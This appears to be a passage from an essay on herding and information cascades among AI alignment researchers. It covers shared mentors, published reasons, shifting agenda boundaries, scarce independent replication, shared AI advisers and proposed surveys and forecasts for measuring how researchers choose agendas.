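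Shared mentors also reduce the amount of information in a sample. Suppose 60 fellows are split evenly among six mentors, and the choices of fellows with the same mentor have a correlation of 0.3. The 60 choices then contain about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 16, independent ones.

Guidance can spread beyond a mentor's students. The LessWrong post *What open source tooling does AI safety research need* describes a survey meant to "borrow the research-taste" of experienced people and turn it into a list of useful software projects. Newcomers might do better work by choosing from such a list, but they would share any mistakes in it.

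A fellowship could measure mentors' influence by asking each fellow to name several mentors she would be equally happy with and then assigning one of them by lottery. Later differences between the mentors' groups would probably come from the mentors. Fellows would lose some control over their placements, and the lottery wouldn't show whether good arguments had persuaded them or they had simply trusted their mentor.

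### Published reasons

Alignment researchers often publish the reasons for their choices. This makes cascades less likely, because a newcomer can check why someone left an agenda instead of guessing. Publishing reasons also makes researchers' judgments more correlated, because a subtle error in a persuasive post can mislead many careful readers.

Still, alignment may be easier to study than most fields because its researchers argue openly. Stock exchanges don't record why people trade, and Zhang had to infer what kidney patients were thinking. Alignment researchers write posts about what their agendas assume and how those agendas might fail, and some have published long dialogues about their disagreements. An analyst can compare the reasons they give and see how many separate arguments support a popular agenda.

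Suppose 40 people explain why they joined an agenda. Thirty repeat an argument from one well-known post, and ten give reasons of their own. If someone later refutes the post, the thirty should reconsider, but the ten have less reason to. If all 40 leave together, or the thirty stay and immediately offer a new argument, the reasons they gave may not have been what mattered to them.

Researchers' public explanations of their choices are helpful evidence, but they show more about what supports a choice than about what caused it. A student may join a research agenda because her friends did and find the arguments for it afterwards, so the most useful explanations would be those written before the choice. People who explain their choices publicly may also have thought more carefully than people who don't.

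### Agendas that change their boundaries

The Lakonishok measure and difference-in-differences both need categories that stay the same over time, but categories in alignment research can change. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted its pragmatic approach in December 2025, it accepted that the broader programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. An analyst who kept the old label would miss this change, but a new label might make it look as if the whole team had left interpretability, even though its members still used many of the same skills and tools.

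Recording each project's problem, method and safety rationale separately would make it easier to see which had changed. Analysts would have to read the papers instead of relying on keywords, and reclassify old papers whenever they changed the categories. They would also disagree about borderline projects, so at least two people should classify a sample independently.

### Few independent checks

Independent checks matter here because a hundred people may trust a result that only one team has tested. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes stricter research standards and reports a pilot study of current practice in ten papers: four on learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on mechanistic interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of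 its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth.

Ten papers are far too few to measure how common independent checks are. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8 percent, so the true share could be more than a quarter. Navaie plans a full study of at least 30 papers. If none of 30 papers had such a check, the upper limit would fall to about 11 percent. He classified all ten pilot papers himself, so we don't know whether someone else would have classified them the same way.

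The study's criterion matters even more. A paper passed only if it cited an outside check of its main claim, but other teams usually check a result after publication, so a paper that five teams later replicated could still have failed. To find out how often anyone verifies alignment results, a researcher would have to follow each claim for several years and search for replications, including failed ones.

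Navaie scored eight influential papers in a separate audit. Navaie describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every area, but in the table the average is zero only in red-teaming and between 0.75 and 1 out of 2 in the other three areas. The audit therefore supports the pilot's finding less strongly than the text suggests.

Navaie recommends that funders spend 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets on trying to refute prominent claims. Such checks would show whether popular results hold up, but not why people believed them. The checkers would need to work independently of the original team, or they might repeat its mistakes.

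### AI tools as a shared adviser

Researchers who have never met may still get similar advice from the same AI system. In one economic model that adds this possibility to cascade theory, people choose between two options one after another. Some privately consult the same AI system and get the same answer, while the others each have an independent private signal. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not who used the AI. A run of identical choices is therefore evidence both that the chosen option is good and that several people were repeating one AI answer.

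Suppose Ann and Bob both choose interpretability, each on evidence that is right 70 percent of the time. Carol has a contrary result that is right 80 percent of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1 against interpretability. If Ann and Bob followed independent evidence, their agreement gives odds of 5.4 to 1 in favour, so Carol joins them. But if each had a 50 percent chance of having consulted the same AI, their agreement gives odds of only 3.8 to 1, so Carol should trust her own result. In this example, AI use prevents a cascade by making their agreement less persuasive.

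AI can also speed up herding. In the model, if the AI is less accurate than people's own evidence, its users tend to follow the crowd sooner than others do. Their choices then stop revealing the AI's answers, and wider use makes a wrong cascade more likely. If the AI is accurate enough, users will go against the crowd when the AI's answer contradicts it. Others can infer that answer and will follow it, so the group ends up wrong exactly as often as the AI is. Between these extremes, a slightly more accurate AI can make a wrong cascade more likely.

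In the model, people know how common AI use is and how accurate the AI is, but alignment researchers know neither. If they underestimate how many colleagues consulted the same system, they will treat repeated advice as independent evidence and become too confident.

### Whether researchers let AI choose their topics

Surveys mostly find that researchers use AI for other work. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), 81 percent of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research, particularly for writing code and editing prose. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of 1,711 academics in which the most common uses were translation, proofreading, drafting and help with literature reviews. According to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, most respondents to a Wiley survey thought AI could not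 replace humans in spotting emerging research trends.

AI may influence researchers' choice of topic less directly, by selecting what they read. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 61 percent of respondents to a 2025 Elsevier survey used AI to find and summarise new studies. A chatbot that keeps recommending the same ten interpretability papers could affect a researcher's choice of topic even if she never asks it what to study.

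A few reports are more direct. In a forum post, one researcher described a day set aside to plan an AI safety grant proposal. The lead author began with ten ideas from ChatGPT, and the group worked on those instead of suggesting its own. The final document was almost identical to ChatGPT's first answer, and the project won funding. This is one person's account, and the post argues against using AI for brainstorming, but it shows how an AI system could set a group's agenda.

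Some papers now disclose whether their authors used AI to find research ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which studies AI-generated research ideas, lists discovering research topics or identifying gaps among its authors' uses of AI. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) states that its authors did not use AI to formulate their research questions. If conferences required all authors to disclose whether they had asked AI for ideas, analysts could compare the topics of those who had and those who hadn't. The comparison would depend on honest answers, and people who ask AI for ideas may differ from others in ways that also affect their topics.

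It is also unclear whether AI advice would push researchers towards the same agenda. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers and identified earlier work that had probably inspired each one. They gave summaries of that work to nine language models and asked for new ideas. Only 12.1 percent of the ideas in the published papers were mainly motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47 to 64 percent of each model's ideas. The models' ideas were narrower in this sense, but only the human ideas had passed peer review. The categories also describe types of research gap rather than agendas, so a researcher who followed the models' advice might combine interpretability with scalable oversight instead of joining whichever field is larger.

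*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a review of 19 studies of other kinds of creative work, which found that AI use made people's output slightly more alike, especially when the task was narrow.

Studies of whole sciences disagree about whether research is narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that those using AI covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics than the others. AI work was concentrated where data were plentiful. But most of it used older machine-learning methods, not chatbots, and the study deliberately excluded computer science.

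*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that few trends changed after ChatGPT's release. Computer science papers had been growing more alike at a nearly steady rate since 2015, and this trend may have slowed slightly after 2021. If alignment topics have also narrowed since 2022, an analyst would have to rule out a continuation of this older trend before blaming AI tools.

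### Three records worth keeping

Fellowships and courses could ask newcomers to rate the main agendas before discussing them, and again after six months and two years. For 500 people a year, three ten-minute surveys would take 250 hours in total. The dated ratings would show who moved towards popular agendas and when, and researchers could compare later surveys with people's initial views. But many newcomers will already have read the same posts, so even their first ratings won't be fully independent. Later changes might also come from learning, so the dossier experiment would still be needed to isolate the effect of popularity. People who leave the field may stop answering, and they may have had the most doubts.

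Programmes could also ask people, when they choose an agenda, to write a short statement of why they chose it, whose advice they took, whether an AI system suggested it and what result would make them leave it. If two people each spent ten minutes classifying every statement, 500 statements would take about 170 hours of work in total. Analysts could later check whether people left when the result they had named appeared. The main weakness is that applicants may write what they think a mentor or funder wants to read. Keeping the statements sealed for two years would reduce this pressure, but people who don't know why they chose their agenda still couldn't report their reasons accurately.

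Forecasts of checkable milestones would supply some of the missing outcomes. For example, researchers could predict how many of ten models with hidden goals a team will diagnose correctly in a blind test at the end of 2027. They would give each forecast twice, before and after seeing the group's average, to show how far they moved towards it. With enough milestones, analysts could apply the overshoot test. This record would take the most work to build, because someone would have to write precise questions, run the tests and settle disputes. It would also cover some agendas better than others, since interpretability tools are easier to test by 2027 than a mathematical theory of agents. Even clear evidence of herding in the forecasts wouldn't show that people had chosen their agendas the same way, because job openings can affect which agenda someone works on but not what they forecast.
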